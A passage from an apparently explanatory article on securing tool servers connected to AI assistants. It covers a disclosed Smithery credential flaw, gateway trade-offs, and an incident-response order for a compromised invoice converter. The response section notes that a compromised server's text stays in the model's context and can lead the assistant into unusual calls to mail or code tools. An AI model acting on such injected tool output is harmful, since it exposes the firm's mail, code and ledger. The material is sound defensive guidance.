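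The researchers reported the flaw on 13 June. Smithery replaced the token the next day and completed its fix on 15 June. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. It also noted that most hosted servers used long-lived keys instead of OAuth, so a thief would have had more time to use any stolen keys.

Two mistakes produced this result, and a narrower token would have limited the damage from the first. The system involved was also closer to a hosting platform than to a company's own gateway, which doesn't build code from strangers. But a gateway holds or can obtain tokens for every server behind it. GitHub acknowledges that its guarantees may fail if an attacker finds a flaw in its gateway, firewall or container software. Operators can reduce the damage from a compromised gateway by storing no long-lived keys in it where token exchange is possible, and by using a separate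 credential for each server where it isn't.

Without a gateway, the tokens sit on employees' computers instead. For a company with hundreds of employees, I think the gateway is the more acceptable risk, because one team can watch it closely and shut off a server for everyone in a minute. The firm with three servers gains much less, because its host can restrict tools and compare their definitions. A hosted gateway from another vendor would also give one more company access to the mail, the code and the ledger.

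### When a server turns out to be compromised

The firm should know its response before it needs it. Microsoft rehearses its own, so that nobody uses the off switch for the first time during an incident. For the converter, the order would be:

1. Disconnect the server. The bookkeeper removes the converter from the assistant, which stops new invoices from reaching the attacker and new text from reaching the model. Conversations that contain the converter's earlier replies should end too, because that text is still in their context.
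2. Revoke the upstream credentials. The firm does this in the accounting system's own settings, without waiting for the vendor, and includes the refresh token. If the accounting system checks only a token's signature and expiry date, an existing access token works until it expires.
3. Rotate the secrets that the converter could have seen. These include any passwords or keys in the invoices and, for a local package, every key on the computer that a sandbox didn't hide. Changing them before step 2 would risk exposing the new ones through access that still works.
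4. Review the logs. The search should start from the last date on which the vendor can show that its systems were clean, which may be weeks before anyone noticed the attack.

Disconnecting the server comes first because it takes seconds, but two people can disconnect it and revoke its access at the same time. If false entries are already appearing in the ledger, revoking access is more urgent. The firm should also hold any supplier payments that depend on the converter's entries. If the server ran locally, someone should copy its logs before wiping the computer.

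The accounting system's log shows which requests used the converter's credential, including those that never passed through the assistant. The assistant's log shows whether the model made unusual calls to the mail or code-hosting tools after reading one of the converter's replies. Neither log will reveal a wrong amount in an otherwise ordinary entry, so the bookkeeper also has to compare each entry from that period with the original invoice in the mailbox.
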